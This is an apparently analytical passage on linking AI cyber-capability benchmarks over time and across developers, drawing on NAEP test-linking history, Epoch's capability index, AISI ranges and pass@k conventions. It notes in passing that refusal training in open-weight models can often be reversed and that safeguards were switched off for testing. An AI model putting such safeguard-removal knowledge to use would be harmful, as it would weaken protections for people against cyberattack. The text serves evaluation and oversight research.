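The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969, used anchors from early on. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) describes how NAEP published roughly half the questions from its 1972–73 mathematics test and reused the rest five years later. Because NAEP never reused a published question, its stock of secret questions from the first tests kept shrinking, which was one of the main reasons for redesigning the assessment in the early 1980s.

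### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP's 1986 reading test reused questions from 1984 and still produced a misleading trend. Scores appeared to fall steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), the assessment's director found the drops "unbelievable". Results in the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline in reading.

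Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the lower scores. They suspected that changes in the assessment process had lowered them, but couldn't determine by how much from the existing data.

A government panel reached a similar view. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. The average scores had also hidden a much wider gap between strong and weak pupils than in 1984. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real, partly because schools were teaching less phonics. Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

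NAEP tested these explanations with a bridge study in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to pupils. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that reading had declined only slightly in 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the report attributed the steep drops mainly to asking the old questions in a different context. It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

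The official series omits 1986. The National Center for Education Statistics reports average scores of 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988 for 17-year-olds, and 211 and 212 for 9-year-olds, on a 500-point scale.

The anomaly shows that identical questions are not enough to link two tests. Context matters too, and for an AI model it includes the test conditions. For example, OpenAI used one setup for its CTFs up to its o3 model and a refactored one from GPT-5 onwards. Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results separate in its analysis, which is the safe choice unless OpenAI runs some models on both setups.

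### Anchors that drift

An anchor can also become easier even when the test stays the same. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that appeared in four science assessments between 1978 and 1988. Pupils got better at it, presumably because acid rain had been in the news rather than because they knew more science.

Contamination has the same effect on a CTF. In the example above, suppose the new model solved 15 of the 20 anchors, but recalled published solutions for two of them and would otherwise have solved 13. Correcting for this raises the old model's estimated score on the new tasks from 33% to 45%, which cuts the new model's improvement from 17 points to five.

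If some anchor items may have leaked, the evaluator can compare the new model's gains on them with its gains on other anchors of similar difficulty, then recalculate the link between the old and new tests without the suspect items that show unusually large gains.

### When to continue a series and when to start another

NAEP starts a new series when a revised test measures a sufficiently different ability. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) describes how it did so for 12th-grade mathematics in 2005. NAEP substantially revised that test again in 2009, but a bridge study found the two versions similar enough to continue the series.

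An evaluator can change a test's procedure and still keep the trend line if it measures the effect of the change. In 2003–04, NAEP ran old and new versions of its long-term assessment in parallel. Haertel recounts that the results differed by only a few points and that NAEP reported both on the existing scale. An AI evaluator can do the same by running models under both the old and new scaffolds. It needs several models because a new scaffold may help some more than others.

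After the reading anomaly, NAEP also separated its long-term trend assessment, which changes as little as possible, from a main assessment that follows the curriculum. In one comparison that Kolen cites, high-school pupils made larger relative gains in writing on the main assessment than on the long-term one. Both results could be right, because the assessments differ in content, question format and the pupils they sample.

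AISI uses the same arrangement on a smaller scale, keeping a 70-task subset for comparisons with earlier models. The results of models that attempt all 96 tasks show how hard the other 26 are relative to the 70, so AISI could eventually place the whole suite on one scale. But the subset won't stay useful indefinitely. NAEP dropped science from its long-term series in 2004 because the questions had become seriously outdated, and hacking techniques probably age faster than school science.

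METR estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks. When it moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated older models. Some of their horizons rose and others fell, although the models had not changed. Horizons from the two versions therefore don't belong on the same graph, and anyone quoting a time horizon should say which version it comes from.

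Shepard recommends small, frequent revisions over occasional overhauls. If AISI replaced 15 of its 70 tasks each year, any two consecutive versions would share 55. After four years only ten of the original tasks would remain, so a comparison over that period would have to link each version to the next. If each link had a standard error of 5 points, the four-year comparison would have a standard error of 10. Shepard accepts this kind of imprecision because recent comparisons matter more than those spanning decades. That seems even truer for AI, where four years covers many generations of models.

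Another useful precaution, from the 1990 report on the anomaly, is to count new questions towards the long-term trend only after two consecutive assessments have used them. For AI, that would mean running new tasks on the current models for one round before relying on those tasks.

### One scale for many tests

Bridge studies link one test to its successor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, link dozens of tests at once, using the models that happen to have taken more than one of them. Their formula is

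score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, *a*, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases, and is lower for a test whose tasks vary widely in difficulty. The approach resembles item response theory, the standard method in educational testing, but it treats the whole benchmark, rather than each question, as one item.

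With slopes of 1, a chain of three models and two tests works like this:

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Newest | – | 88% | 4 |

Test A has a difficulty of 0 by definition. The middle model scored 73% on it, so *C* − *D* = 1 and the model's capability is 1. It scored 27% on test B, so *C* − *D* = −1 and B's difficulty is 2. The newest model scored 88% on B, so *C* − *D* = 2 and its capability is 4. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on test A, near the ceiling. The oldest and newest models never took the same test, but they can be compared because the middle model took both.

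Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates, yet the strongest models' estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The estimates also track METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Given that relationship, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons doubling about every four months.

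The numbers on this scale have no meaning by themselves. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Ho and colleagues solve it by fixing the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

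Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI notes that old values can shift slightly because it refits the whole statistical model whenever new data arrive. A graph of the index should therefore take all its values from one fit.

### How strong the links are

Errors accumulate along the chain. If tests A and B each have 40 independent tasks, the newest model's capability of 4 has a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 5.4, even if the evaluator knows both slopes exactly.

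The slopes are usually unknown, and they can't be estimated from a single linking model. If test B's slope were 0.5, the same scores would give the test a difficulty of 3 and the newest model a capability of 7, doubling that model's lead over the middle one from 3 units to 6. Running the oldest model on test B would help, since the formula predicts a score of 12% with a slope of 1 and 18% with a slope of 0.5. But on 40 tasks, that is a difference of only about two solved tasks.

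Often, few models have scores on both of the tests being compared. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, even though they left out models with three or fewer results. Epoch AI lists scores on three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty: GSM8K (school-level problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (whose hardest problems approach research level). Only five of the listed model versions have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. They scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. No listed model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath.

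Such extreme scores are weak links between tests because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. On a 40-task test, solving two tasks instead of one moves a model's estimated position by 0.7 units, while solving 21 instead of 20 moves it by only 0.1. The full index is stronger than it looks from the five models because it has many other benchmarks that can connect these tests, but a cyber index has fewer such benchmarks.

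Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models have done well on them yet. This could make progress look sudden. If test B's difficulty were really 1.5 and the evaluator estimated it at 2, the first model to do well on it would seem half a unit more capable than it is. Later results would correct the estimate, but by then people might have acted on the apparent jump.

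Faulty tasks have the opposite effect because they lower the highest achievable score. If that ceiling is 90%, ignoring it makes a model that scores 80% look about 0.7 units weaker than it is. Epoch AI therefore rescales CyberGym and ExploitGym to their estimated ceilings before adding them to its cyber index.

The formula's largest simplification is describing each model by a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If an evaluator replaces a test of one skill with a test of another, a model that is unusually good at the second skill will seem to have improved. A model could also become much better at a dangerous capability, such as writing exploits, without its general score changing much. A separate index for each domain reduces the problem, though skills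 also vary within a domain.

### Cyber batteries and ranges on one scale

In June 2026, Epoch AI used a modified version of the method to combine about 15 sets of cyber tests into a Cyber-ECI. These included batteries such as Cybench and CyberGym, as well as AISI's ranges, OpenAI's 15 internal ranges and Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos Preview estimate is for the stronger checkpoint, since Epoch AI scored the early one separately.

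The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is above zero, so the model appears to have been ahead of schedule, but how far ahead is much less certain. Much of the gain came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a test of attacks on blockchain contracts. ExploitGym and ExploitBench were new, and Mythos Preview was one of the few models to do well on them, so an overestimate of their difficulty could account for some of the seven months.

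The result also applies mainly to exploit development, which most of the tests measure. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code and drew no firm conclusion about how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding them.

Each of AISI's ranges enters the index as a single test. Epoch AI calculates the score by dividing the average number of steps a model completes by the number in the full attack. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 out of 32 steps, for a score of 69%.

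Treating all 32 steps as separate items would be a mistake, because item response theory assumes that, for a model of given ability, success on one item doesn't affect success on another. The steps of a range depend on one another, so if a model stalls at step 12, counting the remaining 20 steps as separate failures would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Step counts fit the formula surprisingly well in the simple chain of 32 equal steps described earlier. The formula fits a score only if its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise in a straight line with capability. If capability is the log-odds of passing a single step, each unit of capability adds between 1.1 and 1.2 to the log-odds of the share of steps completed, from 80% success per step to 99%. The share of attacks finished fits badly, because each unit adds about 4.7 to its log-odds at the lower end of that range but only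 1.2 at the upper end.

One very hard step spoils this fit, because the first model to get past it would seem to leap ahead.

Turning a range into one percentage also loses information. A model that stops at step 22 in every run gets the same score as Mythos Preview, whose average combines three finished attacks with runs that mostly stalled earlier. Yet only Mythos Preview has taken over the network. The index also doesn't show which step stopped a model, or whether a high score came from short tasks or from carrying out a long attack. Developers and governments need those details to decide on safeguards, so they still have to look at the range results.

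Epoch AI had to leave one of the most important range results of that spring out of the index because AISI didn't publish the average number of steps that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed on Cooling Tower. AISI could easily prevent this by publishing the number of steps completed in every run.

All-or-nothing ranges are harder still to place. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% and both Astra models scored 100%. Such scores have no finite log-odds, so they show only that Zero Energy's difficulty lies well above Sol's capability and well below Astra's. Ho and colleagues' method adds a small penalty for extreme values, so it would still produce an estimate, but that estimate would depend heavily on the size of the penalty.

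To measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, AISI would need models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on both. There may be no such models, but Cooling Tower might serve as an intermediate step if its difficulty is between theirs.

Weighting also affects the Cyber-ECI. It counts AISI's CTFs as four separate tests, one for each difficulty level, but counts each range as one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark in two effectively doubles its weight. In their original version, every score also counts equally, however many tasks or runs it represents. Dividing the same results differently could therefore move models up or down, and it would be useful to check whether Mythos Preview still leads when the ranges count for more.

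### Using an index to look for acceleration

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic uses an internal version of the index to check whether AI progress is speeding up. A speed-up could be a sign that AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests acceleration.

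| Model at which the trend splits | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios suggest faster progress, but the size of the change depends greatly on where the trend splits. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview, long enough for capability to rise by about 11 points at 67.4 points a year. If these two models determined the later slope and Mythos Preview's score were 5 points too high, correcting the score would lower the ratio from 4.28 to about 2.4. The two earlier splits give a steadier estimate because they leave a longer period after the split.

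An error of that size is plausible. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little information about how far the model's ability exceeds their difficulty. Different reasonable choices of benchmarks can also make the model's strengths more or less prominent.

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. When the rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady. On real data up to 2025, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. They recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, and Anthropic's ratios seem best read the same way.

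Even when an acceleration is real, the index can't show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the one it found to advances by human researchers, but capability scores would rise in the same way if AI systems had produced the improvements.

### When old models are no longer available

Most of these methods require the evaluator to run an older model, which isn't possible after a developer withdraws a closed model.

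If none of the models that took the old test are still available, and the new test shares no tasks with the old one, nothing connects the two sets of results. The identifiability problem then becomes serious, because an evaluator could add the same arbitrary number to every capability and difficulty in the newer set without changing any predicted score. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the data whether the newer models are better. Assuming that the earlier trend continued would fill the gap, but the series could then not be used to check whether it did.

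Educational testers can compare an old test with a new one by giving each to a separate large random sample of pupils from the same year, since the two samples should have about the same average ability. AI evaluators can't do this because there is no comparable population of interchangeable models to sample from.

An evaluator can sometimes compare a withdrawn model with newer models indirectly. If Model 1 and Model 2 both took the old test but only Model 2 is still available, the evaluator can run Model 2 on the new test and use its scores on both tests to link Model 1 to the newer models. Stored transcripts also let an evaluator apply a new scoring rule to a withdrawn model's old attempts, though they can't show how it would have done on new tasks.

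It is better to create the link before it is needed, by running current models on the replacement test while they are still available. At least one of them should have open weights, so that it stays available. AISI found that leading open models were only months behind closed ones, so they should usually score high enough on a new test to be informative. The evaluator needs to save the model's weights, the scaffold and the software that runs the model.

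Such a link can be made with few questions. Truong and colleagues found that once they had measured how difficult each question was, about 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were enough to place another language model. But they chose from a pool of 37,682, and a battery of 70 or 96 cyber tasks offers much less choice.

Measuring the difficulty of each task normally requires results from many models, which is a problem for dangerous capability tests that only a few models have taken. Truong and colleagues needed fewer models because they used each model's success rate on a question instead of a single pass or fail. In their simulations, results from two models were sometimes enough. AISI makes five attempts at each task, but the simulations assumed that each success rate was accurate to about one percentage point, which would take about 2,500 attempts for a task that a model solves half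 the time.

An evaluator who kept anchor tasks in the battery can continue the series even after developers have withdrawn every old model, because the old scores on those tasks are still on file. This isn't possible with a range, so its evaluator needs to run several models on the replacement range before developers withdraw them.

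## Comparing models from different developers

Linking methods fix comparisons over time. The simplest way to compare two companies' models at a given date is for one evaluator to run the same test on both.

### One evaluator, two designs

For its July 2026 study, AISI chose two open-weight models that looked like candidates for the strongest in cyber security when they came out, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, AISI generally averaged ten runs per model, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Matching each open model to an older closed one gave these lags:

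| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The last lag is an inference. V4-Pro does worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the best cyber models of its time, so V4-Pro must be more than seven months behind. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

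Both designs put GLM-5.2 ahead of V4-Pro, but its estimated lag behind the closed models is four months on the component tests and almost seven on the range. This difference is smaller than it looks, because a lag found by matching can only take the values that closed models' release dates allow. The two estimates are one Anthropic release apart, as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out between two and three months apart. If GLM-5.2 had completed about five more steps on the range on average, its lag there would also have been four months.

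AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges, although the other ranges gave broadly similar results. In internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2's lag on The Last Ones falls within that span, so AISI's claim that the gap is narrowing is supported mostly by the narrow tasks.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) gives these results for one battery, ExploitBench, and one range:

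| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones finished | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is not conclusive on either test alone. A six-step gap on the range is borderline with ten runs per model, as it was between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and an eight-point gap is small on 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 scored higher on two very different tests, which is better evidence than either result by itself.

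The joint assessment doesn't estimate a lag, and any estimate depends on what one counts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. Counting finished attacks suggests about three months, because with so few runs, Mythos Preview's three successes in April are statistically indistinguishable from Kimi K3's one (*p* = 0.58). On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 vulnerabilities and Kimi K3 on none. Changing the scoring rule on a single range can therefore change the estimated lag by about as much as switching from a battery to a range.

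The assessment was also incomplete, because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 meant the two institutes could run only some of their tests. CAISI normally combines several benchmarks into one cyber score, on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models.

By December, Moonshot had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI reports that it performs comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, which have stronger security measures than AISI's earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a lag of about four months. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November, so people who wanted to run the model on their own computers waited about five months. The five-month figure is the relevant one for defenders worried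 about attackers removing a model's safeguards. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

In July, AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance suggests that they have. But its tie with Mythos 5 establishes a four-month lag only if older closed models do clearly worse on the same ranges.

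### What developers' own scores count

Most published scores come from the company that built the model. Epoch AI had to work out what each one measured before it could build its cyber index, and its notes show how much a benchmark's name can hide:

| Test | Reported by | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (web applications with known flaws) | OpenAI | Average success per attempt on 34 of the 40 environments |
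| Professional-level CTFs | OpenAI | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
| 15 private cyber ranges | OpenAI | Ranges solved at least once in 16 attempts |
| SCONE-Bench (405 blockchain contracts) | Anthropic | Contracts exploited at least once in 8 attempts |
| Private web-exploit test | XBOW, a security company | Odds of success |

The number of attempts has the largest effect. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Its developer would publish 10% if it reported pass@1 and 72% if it reported pass@12. A rival model that solves the task 40% of the time would look much weaker if its developer reported pass@1 while the first model's developer reported pass@12.

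Converting an average pass@1 score into an average pass@12 score requires results for each task. If a model averages 10% on single attempts, its pass@12 score can be anywhere from 10%, if it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, to 72%, if it has a 10% chance of solving every task on each attempt.

With the number of successes on each task, the conversion is easy. When a model succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the chance that *k* of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is

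pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. One success in 16 attempts gives a pass@12 of 75%, and two give 95%. OpenAI describes its CTF score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt), which leaves some doubt about how it chooses the twelve. If it picked the most favourable twelve, a single success in 16 would earn full marks.

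Scoring The Last Ones the way OpenAI scores its private ranges would hide most of what AISI learned from it. Kimi K3, with a success rate of one in ten, would have an 81% chance of solving the range at least once in 16 attempts. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint, with a success rate of three in ten, would have a 99.7% chance, so both would probably count as having passed. This scoring suits a company that wants to know whether an attack is possible at all, but it is poor for ranking models.

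Leaving out six of the 40 CVE-Bench environments matters less. A model that averages 80% on the 34 that OpenAI uses could score anywhere from 68% to 83% on all 40, depending on its results on the other six. OpenAI also gives its models neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so another company that supplied the description would be running an easier test under the same name.

Even OpenAI's scores for its own models are not all directly comparable. OpenAI changed its CTF setup, as mentioned earlier, and some models have different scores in different system cards, in which case Epoch AI uses the most recent score. XBOW's odds also need to be converted to success rates, because odds of 3 and 9 sound far apart but correspond to success rates of 75% and 90%.

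### CyScenarioBench

Several developers report results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, and these are much easier to compare because Irregular sets the scenarios and every company reports the same statistic, the average share of single attempts that complete a scenario. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular in June 2026 that the companies' numbers were comparable. The two most recent OpenAI scores below come from Irregular's later work with OpenAI.

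| Model | Developer | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Irregular builds each scenario from a real cyber incident. It works out which decisions the attacker faced, arranges them in an attack tree, and creates a new environment around the tree. In some scenarios, the model has to deceive simulated employees or extract a password from meeting recordings. Irregular keeps all the scenarios private, so a model gains little from having read about published CTFs, whichever company trained it.

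With only ten scenarios, the table supports few firm rankings. By the earlier calculation, a gap must be at least about 21 points to be statistically significant. Astra's lead over Mythos 5 is just large enough. The leads of Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview and of Mythos Preview over GPT-5.6 Sol are far too small. Ranking the two models that scored zero would require easier tasks.

Irregular also acknowledges that it hasn't fully explored how the settings used to run a model affect its results. The companies' scores are based on the same tasks and scoring rule, but differences in reasoning effort could still explain part of a gap between them. This is a much smaller problem than comparing pass@12 with pass@1, so an end-to-end design can support comparisons between developers when one outside firm controls the test.

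### Two models called Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a comparison by a single evaluator still misled people because one of the models had changed while its name stayed the same.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (5 May 2026) compared AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of CTFs. Axios concluded that the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was disappearing.

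But AISI had tested an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, the version that Anthropic gave to its partner companies on 7 April was much stronger. About a week after the Axios article, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which outperformed both the earlier one and GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In Epoch AI's view, people who called the two companies' models equal were right about the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners were using a stronger version.

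The range results alone don't settle how the stronger checkpoint compares with GPT-5.5. Across The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, it finished nine of 20 runs, against three of 20 for GPT-5.5 on AISI's later count (*p* of about 0.08). Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench, described earlier, was clearer evidence. Once there was a hard enough component battery, it resolved the question better than the two ranges did.

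Naming the checkpoint beside every score would have prevented most of the confusion. This would take developers almost no effort, because they already know which checkpoints they send to an evaluator and which they release.

### Safeguards and refusals

A model that refuses a task may appear unable to do it. For the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment is therefore a reasonably fair comparison of capability, though not of what customers could get from the models.

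An evaluator without special access has to choose how to score refusals. Suppose a closed model refuses 20% of runs and completes half of the rest, while another model never refuses and completes 45%. The closed model scores 50% and ranks first if the evaluator discards refusals, but scores 40% and ranks second if refusals count as failures. Repeating refused attempts, as AISI did with DeepSeek V4-Pro, is closest to what a determined attacker would do.

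Switching off safeguards may not be enough to measure what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. AISI nevertheless found the model comparable to Mythos 5 and reported no refusals. If the reduction came from further training, someone with the weights may be able to undo part of it. AISI notes that people with such access can often easily reverse refusal training. The published comparison might therefore understate the capabilities an attacker could eventually get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. To measure those, an evaluator would have to try retraining the model first.

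### Equal budgets or each model's best setup

AISI's common limit of 100 million tokens per range run is easy to explain and anyone can check it, but it doesn't give each model the same resources, because developers divide text into tokens differently and charge very different prices. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

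For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro. If each V4-Pro run had a 2% chance of finishing an attack, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded, assuming the runs were independent and failed attempts didn't alert anyone. The 2% is invented, but the example shows that a model that looks harmless at equal tokens could be dangerous at equal cost. Evaluators who care about criminals with small budgets should probably report results at both equal tokens and equal cost.

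The alternative is to give each model its best setup, but evaluators differ in how good a setup they find. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives some large examples from developers' earlier reports. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same part. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Comparing METR's score for the older model with Anthropic's for the newer one would make the newer one look half as capable. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

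In another case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A low score from a developer can therefore reflect how it ran the test, but Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how large such differences usually are.

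Evaluators could publish two results for each model, one with a common setup and one with the best setup they found, along with the hours they spent looking for it. Readers could then see whether a gap between models might be due to a difference in effort, since a developer will usually have spent far longer on its own model than an outside evaluator can.

### Reporting standards

Companies also turn scores into risk levels, which are even harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum lists its members' cyber security thresholds side by side. Amazon's threshold covers help for a "moderately skilled actor", while Microsoft's "High" level includes help for people with low skill. One of Meta's thresholds is reached when a model can compromise a corporate network protected by best practice, but the Forum notes limited agreement on what best practice is. It also warns that words such as "significant"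 leave room for judgement and may make comparable benchmarks difficult to set.

Companies may also assign different official levels to equally capable models because they handle doubt differently. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Another company with the same results might have waited for proof.

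Reporting standards could help readers understand what these labels mean. The proposed STREAM standard covers chemical and biological tests, and NIST's draft guidance covers automated benchmarks in general, but developers don't have to follow either. For cyber tests, the most useful addition would be a table giving the number of attempts and successes on every task. Readers could then drop tasks that another company didn't run and calculate pass@*k* for any number of attempts up to the number made. If the table identifies tasks only by number, a company can publish it without revealing them. The report would also need to state the checkpoint, the token budget, which safeguards were on and how the evaluator treated refusals.

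### Common testing by governments

A government could avoid most of these problems by testing every company's models on the same private tasks. The United States has started something like this for advanced cyber capabilities with the classified benchmarking process mentioned earlier, which comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks developers, who participate voluntarily, for access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to selected partners.

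The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't classified, but the White House hasn't published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite their September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a central role, but its deputy director didn't name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta,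 2026).

This secrecy protects the tasks from contamination, and officials with access may well have the best existing comparisons between American developers, but nobody outside can use or check them. The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order doesn't specify the criteria for a covered model, and that it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres review the assessments, since these centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. That seems sensible, given how often evaluators have found faults in public benchmarks.

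Other common tests are less secret but narrower. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST announced a platform in July that will grade models on unpublished data, but only in selected areas. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI produced through a federal partnership to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Axios reported that Anthropic has said it is creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure the consequences of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. That benchmark will compare the companies' safeguards more than their models' capabilities.

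### How much the choice of design matters

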